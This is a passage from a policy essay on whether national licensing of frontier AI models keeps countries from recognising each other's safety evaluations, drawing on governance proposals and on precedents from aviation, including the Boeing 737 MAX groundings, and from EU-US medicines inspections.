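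### Certificates that several countries accept

Faveri and colleagues would give the central role to private evaluators. Standards bodies would write the standards, and accredited evaluators would certify companies and products against them. They wrote their report for CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, with funding from Google.org.

The report proposes two certificates. One would show that the company's management system, meaning the procedures it uses to identify and control risks, meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The other would cover the product. To make the certificates credible abroad, the report recommends extending the accreditation networks of IAF and ILAC to AI, which would now be up to their successor, Global ACI. Governments could increase demand by favouring certified systems when they buy AI.

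The certificates would still need legal force in other countries. In the third and fourth years of a five-year plan, governments would sign mutual recognition agreements for AI audits and certificates, so partner countries would recognise a system certified in A. Of the four designs, only this one would clearly oblige countries to accept foreign audits and certificates, and the obligation would come from agreements that A and B still have to negotiate.

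Faveri and colleagues recommend a narrow set of common standards that each country could add to, and do not expect countries to adopt identical rules. They compare this to the internet, where a few shared protocols connect very different networks. In the example, B would accept A's certificate for the shared biological-weapons test but could ask for an additional test in its own language. It could also keep its own limit on acceptable risk, unless the agreement made the certificate sufficient for release.

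How much work this saves B depends on what the certificate covers. A certificate for the management system shows that the developer has sound procedures, but not that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. Wasi and colleagues similarly note that certification under ISO 27001, the information security standard, concerns an organisation's processes, whereas a model may respond unexpectedly to prompts that nobody tried at the time of certification. For a frontier model, the product certificate would therefore matter more, and it requires reliable tests.

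In one of the report's case studies, the European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials in 2011, before there were standard methods for measuring whether a material met it, so regulators had difficulty applying the definition. A project called NanoDefine later brought together researchers, industry laboratories and regulators to develop methods, compare results between laboratories and produce software to guide decisions. Faveri and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on definitions and measurements early, and their plan allows 18 months for this.

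Measurement should come first for frontier models too, because a promise to accept certificates is worth little if two competent laboratories get different results on the same model. But a test that governments agree on in the first 18 months may be out of date before the recognition agreements take effect.

### Common methods and separate decisions

Countries could also start by agreeing only on how to report risks. Wasi and colleagues propose a "risk manifest", a standard machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. Their example is for a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It includes the source of the data, two fairness scores, energy use, the system's risk category under EU law, and a warning that the system has not been validated for children. Regulators in different countries would read the same file and apply their own thresholds. If countries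 A and B defined fairness differently, the file would show which measure the developer had used, and neither country would have to change its definition.

A common format makes A's report easier for B to use, but B still has to decide whether to believe it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not that the developer chose representative tests. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to be able to rerun the evaluations on the same test data. B could then have an auditor spot-check A's results before relying on them.

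The format would need additions before regulators could use it for frontier models. It has fields for security weaknesses and misuse, but its core measures are bias, energy use and the origin of data. Repeating an evaluation is also harder when the capability is dangerous. Auditors in B, C and D would need the test questions, and A may not want to share detailed questions about biological weapons.

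Thurnherr and colleagues take sensitivity of this kind into account. They sort the possible work of the EU AI Office and the UK institute into four levels:

- **Collaboration:** the two bodies work jointly on a common problem.
- **Coordination:** each body adapts its own work so that the results are compatible and there is less duplication.
- **Communication:** they exchange information, and neither expects the other to change what it does.
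- **Separation:** each works independently.

Thurnherr and colleagues put mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration, which they consider suitable when the subject is not very sensitive. They put evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model under separation, along with risk thresholds that reflect a country's own priorities. Their example of sensitive work is testing a model for national security threats before release. A licensing authority for frontier models would probably care most about these tests, so mutual recognition under this division would leave out a large part of what the authority needs.

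Suppose 6 of the 20 tests in A use classified information about weapons. B, C and D accept the results of the other 14 and repeat those 6. Together they accept 42 of 60 results, or 70%, and repeat 18 tests. They would save less than 70% of the time and money if the classified tests were the slowest and most expensive.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest a form of duplication that takes fewer resources. Where a method is uncertain, both bodies could interpret the same results separately. If one body's experts found a score reassuring and the other's did not, they could discuss why without rerunning the test.

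When the paper appeared in March 2025, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the EU office had not yet done any technical evaluations. Recognition would have worked mainly in one direction, because the EU office was a regulator and could have used British results, for example on chemical and biological risks, to check whether developers were complying with EU law. The UK institute was not a regulator and had no comparable decisions to make.

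### Why national authorities keep the decision

All four designs leave national authorities in charge of releases, and one of the main reasons is to protect model secrets. Officials who supervise a frontier developer may learn about its algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings. If an international organisation supervised developers instead, rival countries might obtain this information through its staff or by hacking its computers. Trager and colleagues therefore want the developer in A to deal with A's regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between the company and the IAIO.

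Belfield's agency might eventually inspect data centres, so it would have to limit what inspectors see. For example, they could examine a few randomly chosen chips to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features. Industry could oppose wider access, as it did in the 1990s, when US pharmaceutical companies concerned about their trade secrets lobbied against a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

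Standards can reveal secrets even when inspections stay national. Suppose a developer in country A finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A model that used to need 10²⁴ operations now needs 10²³, so the licensing threshold should fall by the same factor. If A explains this to the IAIO, its competitors may learn about the advance. A could recommend the lower threshold without giving a reason, but other countries might then be less willing to agree. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules like those the IAEA uses for intelligence from its members, but expect them to solve only part of the problem.

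The less A reveals about how its laboratory tested the model, the harder it is for B to trust the results. But if B, C and D each run their own tests with deep access, three more groups of people could leak what they learn. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that sharing sensitive information more widely than necessary makes it harder to protect. A developer worried about its secrets might therefore prefer one thorough evaluation that all four countries accept.

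National authorities can also act faster. In the nuclear system, the international agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues consider too political and too slow for AI. Country A's regulator could order a developer there to stop without waiting for other governments. Each country could also choose the legal mechanism that suits it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the UK may want different thresholds from the EU for some local risks.

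These are good reasons for A to supervise its own developer and for B to make its own decision about release. They are weaker reasons for B to repeat A's tests, since B can apply its own limit to A's results.

### Adding a rule against repeated tests

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical products and runs systems for testing them. According to Trager and colleagues, its testing bodies review each other's work, and it does not allow jurisdictions to duplicate tests, so that countries cannot make the process more burdensome or political. The paper mentions this only as an example of how an industry can organise monitoring, and its plan for the IAIO does not include a ban on duplicate tests.

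The IAIO could add such a duty by requiring countries to accept test results obtained under the shared standard as a condition of certification, just as it could require them to restrict trade. B would then risk its certificate if it repeated all 20 tests without good reason. But certification covers regulators, and B would also need some assurance about the laboratory in A. The accreditation system that Faveri and colleagues recommend could provide that assurance. In Belfield's design, the duty could become one of the agency's safeguards, although cutting off a country's chips seems a disproportionate response to a few repeated tests.

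Any such rule would need exceptions. B should be able to repeat a test if it has reason to suspect an error, the developer has since changed the model, or the method is out of date. National security is a harder case. B would probably refuse to sign a rule that never let it cite security, but if it could do so without giving reasons, it could repeat all the tests on weapons and cyberattacks, and the rule would achieve little for frontier models.

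Joint testing may offer a compromise. B's experts could take part in A's evaluation, so the developer goes through one set of tests and B knows how the evaluators obtained the results. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend joint testing for the EU and the UK once the EU office has the technical staff, and note that the UK institute has already run joint evaluations with the United States, Japan and Singapore. For the most sensitive tests, A would still have to trust B's experts with the information it wants to protect.

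## The argument that national licensing keeps evaluations from counting abroad

In all four designs, country B has to accept country A's tests only if governments add a rule or sign a further agreement. A better treaty might fill that gap. A more pessimistic view is that licensing itself gives B's authorities reasons to refuse. Research on trade and financial regulation supplies much of the material for this argument, which has four premises:

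1. A licensing authority answers to its own country for any harm, so it will not rest a decision on tests it did not control.
2. Shared standards are minimums with open terms such as "acceptable risk", so each authority adds requirements of its own.
3. Once a country has built up a national evaluator and regulator, they have staff, budgets and influence to protect.
4. Control of market access is useful in bargaining, so governments withhold recognition for reasons unrelated to safety.

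According to this argument, layered governance makes national barriers to recognizing evaluations more durable, because it gives each country an institution with the power and the motive to disregard foreign ones.

### Answering at home for harm

Suppose B's regulator admits the model and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in B. B's parliament will summon the regulator and is unlikely to accept the answer that a laboratory in A found the model safe. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this internal accountability, which officials owe to people in their own country. Officials owe external accountability to people elsewhere whom their decisions affect, such as a foreign developer. Nicolaidis and Shaffer judge that US officials have a lot of internal accountability and little external accountability.

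A hypothetical example shows how this can lead to too much testing. Repeating a test costs the developer €100,000 and the regulator €2,000 in staff time. The repeat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing €10 million of harm, so its expected benefit is €10,000. That is less than the total cost of €102,000, but a regulator that counts only its own €2,000 and the harm in B will order the test. If the possible harm is €1 billion, the expected benefit rises to €1 million and the repeat is worth the money. A regulator that ignores the developer's costs can therefore order wasteful tests for minor risks but still be right to order them for catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for licensing frontier models.

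Fear of a catastrophe can also end recognition that already exists. Before the attacks of September 2001, countries largely accepted each other's rules for packing shipping containers. Afterwards, the US no longer considered foreign checks adequate and pressed countries with important ports to let US customs agents monitor the screening there. This gave the US more control, but its agents worked alongside foreign officials instead of repeating every check at home. Joint testing would be the equivalent for AI.

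The premise is also flawed because a government can control a decision without controlling every test behind it. In the chemicals system, governments accept foreign data and are still responsible for what they allow on the market.

Recognition also needs an accountable authority on each side. When the EU and the US negotiated their 1997 agreement on industrial goods, European officials doubted that US regulators could vouch for US laboratories, because the US had no coordinated system for accrediting them. The EU insisted that governments make the commitments even where private bodies did the work, and the US set up a programme to oversee its laboratories. Nicolaidis and Shaffer conclude that the bodies responsible for oversight at home can make the most credible promises abroad. In this case, a stronger national authority made recognition easier. A supervisor in A that can inspect laboratories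 and report errors may be enough, even if it does not issue licences.

### Minimum standards and open terms

International standards often become vague during negotiation. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* describes how networks of financial regulators settle disputes by removing the provisions that individual states object to. These networks also tend to write standards in general terms because their members are so diverse. If countries A to D did this, they might agree that a model must not pose an "unacceptable" risk of helping with cyberattacks and leave each regulator to decide what counts as unacceptable.

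National AI regimes may differ in what they govern as well as in their wording. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the US, the EU and China turn AI into a security issue, by mapping the connections between terms. It concludes that the three are not governing the same thing, and that initiatives which treat their "AI safety" regimes as equivalent "risk mistaking semantic overlap for substantive alignment". In Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), the law student Aryan Sharma similarly contrasts the EU's risk categories with China's emphasis on controlling content in advance. A regulator concerned with forbidden political content would learn little from a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

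When countries worry about the same dangers, a shared standard at least gives their authorities the same information to compare. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, proposes a standard summary for evaluations that would state the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether an evaluation done for the EU meets its own threshold without commissioning another one. Evaluators could still use different methods, since only the reporting would be uniform.

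Open terms therefore explain why a country would add tests better than why it would repeat them. If B's law defines unacceptable risk to include cyberattacks in B's own language, B can accept all 20 results from A and order a twenty-first test, which gives the developer more work but doesn't disregard any of A's results.

Regulators also seem to be moving closer together without a world regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, among US states and internationally, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This agreement is modest because each developer writes its own framework. Work on test methods is more directly relevant to mutual recognition. UK AISI expects guidance from the network of government institutes to make evaluations more comparable.

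### Institutions with something to protect

Some of these institutions are about to grow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI policy blueprint that would make a strengthened CAISI the US government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. Once such an institute has hired several hundred people, accepting another country's evaluations could make some of their jobs look unnecessary.

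In electrical safety, for example, the 1997 agreement required the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, to recognise laboratories that European governments had designated. OSHA was reluctant, and Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that it obstructed the agreement where it believed its mission was at risk. Few others in the US had a reason to press for recognition. US manufacturers did not need outside certification to sell electrical equipment in Europe, and most had little trouble with OSHA's requirements. The laboratories that OSHA had already approved would only have gained competitors. For AI, private evaluators in B could also resist recognition to avoid new competitors, even if B's regulator favoured it.

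Some governments may also want to build a domestic testing industry. Christoph expects that countries with ambitions in AI may prefer their own assurance systems, even at a higher cost, because these develop local expertise. This aim is legitimate, but it gives B a reason to repeat A's tests however good they are.

Institutions can also gain from recognition. The US telecommunications regulator used to certify new equipment itself. Since 1998 it has let private laboratories do so, which helped make recognition of foreign laboratories possible. Overstretched agencies can move staff to more urgent work, as US medicines officials hoped to do. AI institutes could also benefit, because qualified evaluators are scarce. If B accepts A's tests for software flaws, B's experts have time to investigate a risk that nobody else has studied.

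Regulators are also more willing to accept a foreign standard if they feel some ownership of it. Letting B's evaluators help write the shared tests might therefore promote recognition more than cutting their budget would.

The premise probably holds where an evaluator has spare capacity and clients who benefit from its protection. But it is a weak objection to licensing in particular, because a government institute with no power over releases also has staff and a budget to defend.

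### Market access as a bargaining chip

A government with a large market can ask for something in return for recognition. B might accept A's evaluations only if A lowers a tariff or supplies more chips. According to Verdier, states are also tempted to use the access that others grant under an agreement while avoiding their own duties to maintain high standards and open their markets, and their partners cannot easily check whether they comply.

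Bargaining over recognition can also hurt B, whose companies and hospitals may have to wait for a model that their competitors in A already use. They have a reason to lobby for recognition, although Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn that such users often organise less well than the firms that benefit from protection. Small countries have little to bargain with, because a developer can leave their markets without losing much.

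Bargaining can also spread recognition. If countries A and B recognise each other's evaluations, developers in C are at a disadvantage and will press their government to negotiate the same terms. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this a possible "contagion effect". By linking recognition to other issues, countries can also compensate reluctant partners and penalise those that break their promises.

Governments can already bargain by raising tariffs, restricting exports or excluding foreign suppliers from public contracts. Licensing adds a less conspicuous tool, because a regulator can refuse a licence for political reasons and present the refusal as a technical judgement about safety.

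Countries can make this harder by writing duties into the shared standard. NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, required each country to approve testing bodies in the others on terms no less favourable than those for its own. A standard for AI could include the same rule and also require written reasons for repeating a test. There is a precedent in a 1998 WTO case about a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body criticised the US certification process because it was not transparent or predictable and gave those countries no formal chance to respond. If B had to identify a fault in A's method instead of just citing security, A could answer the criticism or correct the fault.

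### The comparison that matters

The conclusion that layering makes borders "more durable" depends on what layering is compared with. National licensing clearly preserves borders compared with a world regulator whose single licence is valid everywhere, but none of the four proposals would create such a regulator.

A fairer comparison is with national licensing without a shared standard. Suppose A, B, C and D each write 20 tests of their own, and no country's results count in another. The developer then faces 80 tests. With a shared standard and the incomplete recognition described earlier, in which B accepts all 20 results, C accepts 12 and D accepts none, the developer faces 48. If no country accepted another's results, the total would again be 80, but the developer could prepare for one set of methods instead of four. Ho and colleagues also expect shared standards to reduce the burden on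 national regulators of identifying which safety rules are necessary.

Layering compares less favourably with a world without licences. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that countries recognise a great deal by default, because they import goods made under foreign rules without deciding to accept those rules. Similarly, if B has no licence and people there use a model from A over the internet, B in practice accepts whatever oversight A provides. Introducing a licence replaces this default acceptance with a decision that can go against the developer, and to that extent the argument is correct. However, default acceptance applies equally to a model that nobody has evaluated and one that a good laboratory has tested for months.

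### Three thought experiments

**Different tolerance of risk.** A and B have identical standards and tests. The laboratory in A finds that the model raises novices' success rate on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5. A grants the licence because its law permits an increase of up to 6 points, but B permits an increase of only 1.5 points.

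B can accept the measurement and still refuse the licence, which contradicts the premise that a regulator will not base a decision on tests it did not control. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest handling such differences this way, with authorities aligning their methods of setting and measuring thresholds so that they can recognise each other's measurements.

The whole uncertainty interval lies below A's limit, but B's limit falls inside it, so B may want a more precise result even if it fully trusts the laboratory. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many participants. If B accepts A's data, it can add to the original group and recruit only three times that number, instead of the four times it would need if it rejected the data. Recognition still saves a quarter of the work, and A and B could save more by making the original trial large enough for the strictest country.

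This time one evaluator is accredited in both countries and runs the 20 shared tests once. B's government then adds a classified test for cyberattacks. The model fails it, and B refuses the licence without giving details.

Distrust of a foreign laboratory cannot explain the refusal, because B itself has approved the evaluator. B may have a good reason to keep the test secret, since developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But B could also have chosen a pass mark that only its own companies' models reach. Outsiders cannot tell these two cases apart, so the secret test is both the best support for the bargaining premise and the hardest evidence to interpret.

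A similar problem already exists with US testing. Chesterman notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that US scrutiny of frontier models before release is voluntary and that its benchmarking process is classified. Other governments therefore cannot easily tell how far that process overlaps with their own tests.

B could limit the damage without publishing the test questions. Before the developer applies, B could deposit a sealed copy of the test and the pass mark with a security-cleared reviewer. The reviewer could later confirm that B had not changed them and had applied them to domestic models too. B should also warn A in confidence about the failure, because the model is already in use in A and a real danger would threaten A's population first.

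A grants the licence in March and suspends it in June. If B had accepted the licence outright, the agreement would have to specify whether permission in B also lapses. If it lapsed automatically, hospitals in B would lose the model because of a foreign authority's decision. If it did not, the model would remain on sale in B based on a judgement that A had withdrawn.

If B had accepted only the test data and issued its own licence, it would need to know why A suspended its licence. An error by the laboratory would undermine the data in both countries. A failure of the safeguards after release would be new evidence for B to consider, while an unpaid fee in A would hardly matter. B needs prompt notice of the suspension and the reasons for it, whichever form of recognition it chooses.

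This case supports part of the accountability premise, because B needs an authority that can act when circumstances change. It also shows why recognition works better when A has one too. Otherwise, nobody in A would have suspended anything, and B might have learned of the problem from an accident. A suspension may still achieve little if users have already downloaded the model. Nicolaidis and Shaffer make the same point about satellite television, that countries can usually withdraw recognition formally but may be unable to stop what has already crossed the border.

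### Centralised and fragmented governance

The argument about licensing is part of an older debate over whether AI needs one central international body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of international institutions that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Countries could still easily accept each other's evaluations under such a patchwork, and a central body would not guarantee that they did.

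The table applies their six criteria to recognition. The first three columns summarise their analysis, and the last adds what each criterion could mean for evaluations.

| Criterion | Does it favour centralisation? | Historical example | Possible effect on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules | A strong body could enforce a duty to accept tests |
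| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental agreements made taking part expensive | One agreement could replace many bilateral ones |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 | Tests could be out of date before countries adopt them |
| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join | Wide membership could leave terms such as "acceptable risk" undefined |
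| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Developed countries moved talks on intellectual property between organisations until they got their way | Governments could favour the body with the easiest tests |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO over decades | National institutes could converge without a central body, but slowly |

Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For evaluations, the danger would be that every country has to accept an obsolete test. National regulators would have good reason to ignore the test, and the central body might block a better one.

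Much of the later work accepts that several institutions will govern AI side by side. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recommend strengthening existing institutions and the coordination between them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider networks the only form of cooperation that can keep up with AI. Both approaches allow for recognition as long as the institutions use compatible tests, but the tests may not stay compatible. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) draws on competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states set up new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. If B and C joined rival bodies with different tests, recognition between them would be difficult whether or not they had licences.

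Chesterman argues that this discussion pays too little attention to power. Private companies decide what to build, which safeguards to use and when to release a model. A developer could refuse to give an evaluator that B trusts access to its model, or decide not to sell in B. The four premises concern only the motives of governments, so they leave out developers, who can prevent recognition before a regulator has anything to consider.

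The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues for accepting regulatory divergence. It describes 2025 as the year when debate turned from international coherence to regulatory fragmentation, and it expects governance to develop where organisations use AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments. This is persuasive for many applications, since countries have different health systems and credit laws, but less so for the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model, which are much the same wherever people use it.

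Legal scholars give more weight to the costs. Sharma argues that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while medium-sized ones have to stay out of some markets or accept legal risks. Companies may also delay a product because they cannot predict how regulators will enforce unclear duties. Sharma proposes mutual recognition agreements between countries with substantively similar requirements as one remedy. Sharma relies on laws and individual enforcement cases and does not measure the costs. The argument also applies less to the few large companies that build frontier models than to smaller firms.

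### Evidence for and against the premises

Cihon and colleagues suggest using expert surveys and analysis of institutions' documents to monitor whether the institutions contradict each other, coordinate their work and fill gaps. This would show whether standards are converging, but recognition also depends on what regulators do with individual test reports.

Country rankings have a similar limitation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index with a section on mutual recognition and enforcement across borders, checks whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international arrangement and whether the country has an AI cooperation agreement. A country could meet both criteria without ever accepting a foreign evaluation. Regulators' decisions, with the reasons for each repeated test, would provide more direct evidence.

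| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators answer at home for harm | They rely on more foreign tests once the law protects officials who do so in good faith | They accept foreign tests as often as institutes that have no power over releases |
| Open terms lead to national additions | They add most requirements where the standard leaves terms undefined | They add just as many where the standard is precise |
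| Institutions protect themselves | They accept fewer foreign results as their own staff grows, although foreign laboratories are no worse | They use new staff for tests that nobody else runs |
| Governments use recognition in bargaining | They favour allies' laboratories over better ones elsewhere, or grant recognition in exchange for trade concessions | They accept sound tests from a country with which they have a trade dispute |

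Even if all four premises were true, licensing might not be what keeps evaluations from counting abroad. To test this, researchers would need to compare a country's use of foreign evaluations before and after it introduced a licence, including those its companies and public bodies had relied on informally. They would also need to compare that country with similar ones that had no licence, because a government that already distrusts foreign tests may be more likely to introduce licensing.

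## How recognition has worked in aviation, medicines, medical devices and IT security

Nobody can make that comparison for AI yet, because so few countries license frontier models. Older industries do show that national licensing and recognition can exist together. In aviation, medicines and medical devices, national authorities have controlled access to their markets for decades while accepting some foreign checks. Many governments also accept foreign security certificates when they buy IT products.

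### Aviation: accepting the certificate itself

Every airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness from its country of registration. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for these certificates under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 33 of the treaty, reproduced in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), member countries must recognise each other's certificates and pilots' licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the ICAO minimum. An airliner from country A can therefore land in country B without a second certificate from B. South Africa cited the article in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for ICAO's assembly.

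The Convention also allows for disagreement. Under Article 38, a country that cannot or does not want to follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft falls short of an international standard, the shortfall must be recorded on its certificate, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. A similar rule would suit AI evaluations. If country A did not want to run the agreed test for cyberattacks, it could declare this. Country B would then know which test to run itself and could accept the other results.

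Article 33 covers individual aircraft, not the approval of new designs. If an airline in B buys a new type of aircraft from a manufacturer in A and registers it at home, B's authority has to approve the design. Bilateral agreements reduce this work. Under the EU-US agreement, in force since 2011, each side accepts many of the other's findings and examines selected parts of a design itself. Releasing a foreign AI model in B is more like registering a new type of aircraft there than letting a foreign airliner land. The bilateral agreements are therefore a better precedent for frontier models than Article 33, although they impose a weaker duty.

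### Who checks the aviation authorities

Country B can trust country A's certificates only if A's authority does its job. Since 1999 ICAO has run compulsory audits of its members' oversight systems. The auditors look at a country's aviation law, how it trains inspectors and issues licences, and whether it follows up safety problems. They do not certify airlines or aircraft. ICAO cannot stop a country's airlines from flying, but it can publish the results and warn other members of a serious safety concern.

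The US also runs its own checks. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for assessing foreign authorities in August 1992 and began publishing the results in 1994, according to FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). The programme applies to countries whose airlines fly to the US or sell seats jointly with US airlines. It assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines rather than the airlines themselves, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA puts countries that meet ICAO's standards for safety oversight in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2.

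Costa Rica's case shows how a bad rating can restrict a country's airlines. It had been in Category 1 since 1996. The FAA reassessed it in October 2018, discussed the results with Costa Rican officials the following February and then moved it to Category 2. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US services but not start new ones. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows that by April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1 and Bangladesh was in Category 2.

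This is close to the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues propose for AI, except that here a single country with a large market enforces it. The penalty is also milder than a ban on imports or chips. It gives the weaker authority a reason to improve without cutting off existing traffic, and an AI agreement could copy it by refusing new models while allowing those already on sale to remain. The weakness is that the country with the largest market assesses everyone else, and few countries could put comparable pressure on the FAA if its own oversight failed.

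### The Boeing 737 MAX

That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017. A MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases faulty data from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Other authorities usually follow the one in the manufacturer's country. This time, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day the FAA told foreign authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, and several other authorities followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

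| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared its return | Days after the US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
| EU (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| China (CAAC) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

The three authorities grounded the aircraft within two days of each other, but the first and last to declare it safe again did so more than a year apart. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

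EASA used the time to examine the aircraft independently. Its engineers reviewed the flight controls beyond MCAS, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft. It also set slightly different conditions, such as letting pilots disconnect a distracting false stall warning and temporarily banning certain high-precision landings. The Chinese delay is harder to interpret. The authority cited safety requirements, but relations between China and the US were poor and the pandemic had reduced the need for aircraft. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed.

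A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had meanwhile examined the original certification. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing had supplied the information in fragments to different groups of officials. This weakened other authorities' grounds for relying on the FAA. In January 2021, EASA announced that it would examine US designs more closely itself.

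The legal duty to recognise certificates did little to slow the groundings of the 737 MAX in 2019. A US appeals court had enforced that duty in 1981, when it ruled that the FAA had acted unlawfully by barring foreign DC-10s from US airspace after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979. European authorities had cleared their DC-10s to fly, and the court held that the FAA had to respect the foreign certificates unless the requirements behind them fell below the international minimum. In 2019 many authorities closed their airspace to the MAX without finding that US requirements fell below that minimum. With hundreds of people dead, a government would have found it much harder to justify admitting the aircraft than banning it.

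For AI, this supports the premise that regulators are held accountable at home for harm, but it does not support giving up on recognition, because authorities continued to accept US certificates for other aircraft. A recognition agreement for frontier models could likewise let B suspend one model at once, provided B gives its reasons and a date for reviewing the decision. The date matters more for AI than for aircraft. An airliner can stay in service for 25 years, so a delay of 379 days is costly but bearable, whereas a frontier model may be out of date before such a delay ends.

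### Medicines: 21 years to accept factory inspections

The EU and the US signed their 1997 agreement on industrial goods in 1998, and one of its annexes covers inspections of factories that make medicines. Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as hygiene, record-keeping and quality control. As in the chemicals system, each side still decides for itself which products to approve.

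The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes the 1998 annex as "never fully implemented". One reason was the number of authorities the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to assess. National inspectorates carry out inspections in the EU, and the FDA had to assess each one. It had assessed few by the end of the three-year transition period, and ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

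The EU and US tried again with more thorough checks. From May 2014, teams from each side audited the other's supervisory system, according to *EU & US MRA Fully Operational*, an article by the consultancy CAI. The two sides amended the annex in 2017, and that June the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to a level equivalent to the EU's. The FDA began recognising inspections by eight EU members on 1 November 2017 and had until 15 July 2019 to assess the rest, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017).

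| Date | EU members whose inspections the FDA accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 |
| 1 June 2018 | 14 |
| 28 November 2018 | 20 |
| 29 April 2019 | 24 |
| 11 July 2019 | 28 |

Slovakia was the last country to be recognized, four days before the deadline and 21 years after the two sides signed the original agreement. The first eight countries did not have to wait for Slovakia. The same approach worked for veterinary medicines, where recognition began with 16 EU members in May 2023 and covered all 27 in May 2026.

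Recognition also takes less work when each side has a single authority. The EU assessed one US agency, while the FDA assessed 28 national ones. For frontier models, a foreign partner would have to assess only one EU body rather than one in each member country, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models for the whole Union.

### What the inspections agreement has saved

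Mutual recognition mainly saves inspectors' time. EU and US authorities used to inspect many of the same factories. Now EU countries do not repeat FDA inspections in the US, and they expect the FDA not to repeat theirs. *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, from Belgium's medicines regulator (FAMHP), notes that this avoids duplicate work. Inspectors can skip well-run factories in Ireland or New Jersey and visit sites that no reliable authority has checked.

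Importers also save money. EU law requires them to test each batch of medicine from outside the Union. Since July 2019 they have been able to skip these tests for human medicines from the US if the manufacturer did them there and supplies a certificate with the batch. This second saving began only once the FDA had recognised every EU member, so the slowest countries delayed part of the benefit.

The agreement's scope is still narrow. Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma could be added later, but for now each side inspects those factories itself. Human blood, tissues and organs are excluded. Both sides keep the right to inspect any factory at any time. EMA describes this as exceptional. Keeping that right probably made the agreement easier to sign, because neither side had to promise never to inspect for itself.

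Reliance has since extended beyond the original agreement. In October 2025, after a pilot programme, EU authorities began to rely on some FDA inspections in other parts of the world. They decide case by case and can use the FDA's report to postpone their own inspection. An AI agreement could expand in a similar way. B might begin by accepting tests that A's institute runs on models from A's developers, and later consider the institute's tests of models from a third country.

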